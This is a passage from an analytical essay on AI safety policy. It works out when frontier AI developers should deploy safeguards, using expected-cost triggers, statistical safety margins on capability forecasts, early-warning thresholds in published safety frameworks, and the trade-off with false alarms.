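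If a forecaster sets the shared error too small, a simulation can't correct it. In the 2015 UK election, Hanretty and colleagues' 90% interval for the Conservatives ended at 305 seats, 21 short of a majority, but the party won a majority. Running a million simulations instead of 2,000 would not have helped much if the assumptions stayed the same. Someone forecasting AI capabilities from only a few past crossings should set the shared error larger than those crossings suggest.

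### How likely a crossing must be before acting

Suppose that putting safeguards in place now costs *c*, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer waits and the model has crossed, the loss is *L*. With a probability *p* of a crossing, the expected cost of waiting is *pL*, so acting is cheaper when

p > c/L.

If safeguards cost $100 million and acting late would cost $2 billion, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. It doesn't need to believe that a crossing is likely. (These figures are illustrative.)

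The formula assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half, the developer gains *L*/2 by acting in time, and the trigger doubles to 10%. Real safeguards are imperfect. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

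The trigger also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The developer pays most of *c*, but much of *L* falls on other people. If a company would bear only a tenth of the $2 billion and counted only that share, its trigger would be 50% instead of 5%. This is a good argument for outside rules, or at least for publishing the trigger before a model gets near it.

### Turning the trigger into a safety margin

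A developer can convert a probability into a distance on the index. If the combined uncertainty is σ, it should act when its best model is

zσ

points below the best estimate of the threshold location, where *z* is the number of standard deviations that leaves the chosen probability in the tail of a bell curve. For a 5% chance of being late, *z* is 1.645. With σ at 5 points, the margin is 8.2 points, which takes six months at 16.4 points a year.

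| Accepted chance of being late | Margin | Time before the estimated crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 points | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 6.4 points | 4.7 months |
| 5% | 8.2 points | 6.0 months |
| 1% | 11.6 points | 8.5 months |

Better forecasts reduce the margin, which gives a company a reason to pay for better tests. Cutting σ from 5 points to 3 would let the company wait another two and a half months at the 5% level.

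The margin is also fairly insensitive to *L*, which nobody can estimate well. If *c* is $100 million and the estimate of *L* rises from $1 billion to $20 billion, the trigger falls from 10% to 0.5% and the margin grows from 6.4 to 12.9 points. A twentyfold difference in estimated damage therefore moves the date of action by less than five months.

However, a single new model can exceed the previous model's score by more than the margin. Mythos Preview scored 9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 61 days earlier. If Opus 4.6 had scored 8.5 points below a threshold, an 8.2-point margin would not have triggered action, and Mythos Preview would have scored half a point above the threshold.

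The margin therefore has to cover the next model as well as the current one. Average growth over 61 days is 2.7 points. If the size of each step is uncertain by another 3 points, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points. The margin becomes 2.7 + 1.645 × 5.8, or about 12.3 points, which is nine months of progress at the average rate. Even then, a 9-point jump from just outside the margin would produce a model with a 25% chance of having crossed the threshold. A developer can limit this risk by testing during training, before its staff start using the finished model.

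Developers can use these margins to determine when safeguards should be working. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that addressing severe risks can take significant resources and lead time. If a safeguard takes as long to build as Anthropic's jailbreak-finding system, the lead time adds about 10 points to the 8.2-point margin, so work has to start about 18 points below the threshold, more than a year before the expected crossing.

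### Early-warning levels and testing intervals

Several safety frameworks include some form of early warning. Google DeepMind (2024) announced "early warning evaluations" in May, and planned to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets alert thresholds meant to flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. This is the right aim because it takes the next model into account. But an alert can draw on expert opinion and other sources as well as test results, so outsiders would find it hard to predict.

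The same version added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that begin below the critical levels. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment. There are none for cyber so far, though Google may add others later.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, comes closest to the margin described above. It calls for developers to publish two kinds of benchmark score for their thresholds: an early warning score, below which the developer is confident that a model has not crossed the threshold, and a best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. The gap between the two is a public safety margin. The template also calls for periodic forecasts to the chief executive and staff of when models will reach the company's warning levels.

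| Framework | Warning before the threshold | When testing or reporting happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No separate level, though the policy says earlier or easier-to-measure ones may be sensible for AI research | A risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
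| Google, version 3.1 | Alert thresholds, plus tracked levels in some areas | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again if a later version improves enough to undermine the safety argument |
| OpenAI | The High level comes before Critical, and a model counts as over a threshold if OpenAI can't rule it out | Before release, and sometimes during development |
| METR's template | A published early warning score | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every six months |

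If models are tested at fixed intervals, progress between tests can use up the margin. At 16.4 points a year, scores rise 8.2 points in six months, which equals the margin in the earlier example. If a model is just outside the margin at one test, its successor could be at the best estimate of the threshold by the next, with an even chance of having crossed it. Retesting after a set increase in compute helps but can miss gains from better training methods, which is why METR's template includes both a fixed interval and a compute rule. Google says it may test more often or move its alerts if progress becomes too fast for its buffer.

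### The cost of false alarms

Critics of low triggers can object that most alarms will be false. If a developer always acts at a probability of exactly 5%, and its probabilities are accurate, the model will not have crossed in 19 cases out of 20. Each alarm can be disruptive. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first, and that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake. Some of that disruption would fall on security staff who use a model to defend their own systems.

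Frequent alarms could also weaken the policy, because staff may stop taking them seriously or the company may raise the trigger to avoid them. Google's framework allows the company to reset an alert if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A reset is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company under commercial pressure could misuse this option.

The decision rule already accounts for false alarms. At a trigger of 5%, twenty alarms do as much harm as the one late response they prevent. Most of the alarms would also be early rather than mistaken, because capabilities keep rising. In the example with an 8.2-point margin, if progress continued at the same rate, the index would be 8.2 points above the best estimate of the threshold a year after the alarm, and there would be a 95% chance that a model had crossed by then. The developer would have needed the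 safeguards anyway, so the loss from the alarm is having them running some months too soon.

There have been too few actual alarms to settle the question. OpenAI later confirmed its alarm about Astra. But its precaution with GPT-5 in biology and Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4 may have been premature, since neither company had clear evidence that its model could help a novice build a weapon.

The objection is strongest against a single low trigger that sets off an expensive response. A developer can avoid this by giving each response its own trigger, set higher for more expensive responses. With *L* at $2 billion, extra monitoring that costs $40 million is worth starting at a probability of 2%, and a delayed release that costs $400 million is worth it at 20%, provided that each would prevent the whole loss. With σ at 5 points, the monitoring would start 10.3 points below the threshold and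 the delay 4.2 points below it, about four and a half months later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* allowed for a cheaper first step of this kind. If a model set off a warning before safeguards were ready, the company could either pause or run more precise tests to make sure the model had not reached the critical level.

Competition makes every response more expensive, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that every developer would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. If rivals had to stop at the same point, each would lose less from a false alarm, and a lower trigger would be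 easier to justify. The proposal doesn't specify exactly where the threshold for the first check would be or how a developer would pass that check.
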